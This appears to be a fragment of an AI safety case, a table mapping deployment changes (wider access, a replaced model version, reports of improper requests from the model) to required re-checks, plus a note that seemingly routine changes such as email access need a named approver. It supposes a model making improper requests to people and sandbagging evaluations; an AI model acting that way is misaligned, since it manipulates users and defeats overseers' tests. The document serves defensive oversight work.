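| More people can open system R | The same per-target rate gives a higher total | The calculation, and the trial if the new people differ from the old |
| A new version replaces the model | The results belong to the old version | Stage tests and the human trial |
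| Somebody reports an improper request from the model | The model may be trying, and the trial may have missed how | A check for sandbagging, then the human trial |

Some of these changes won't look like safety decisions to the people who make them. An administrator who connects the assistant to the company's email may only want better meeting summaries. The claim should therefore name someone who must approve such changes.
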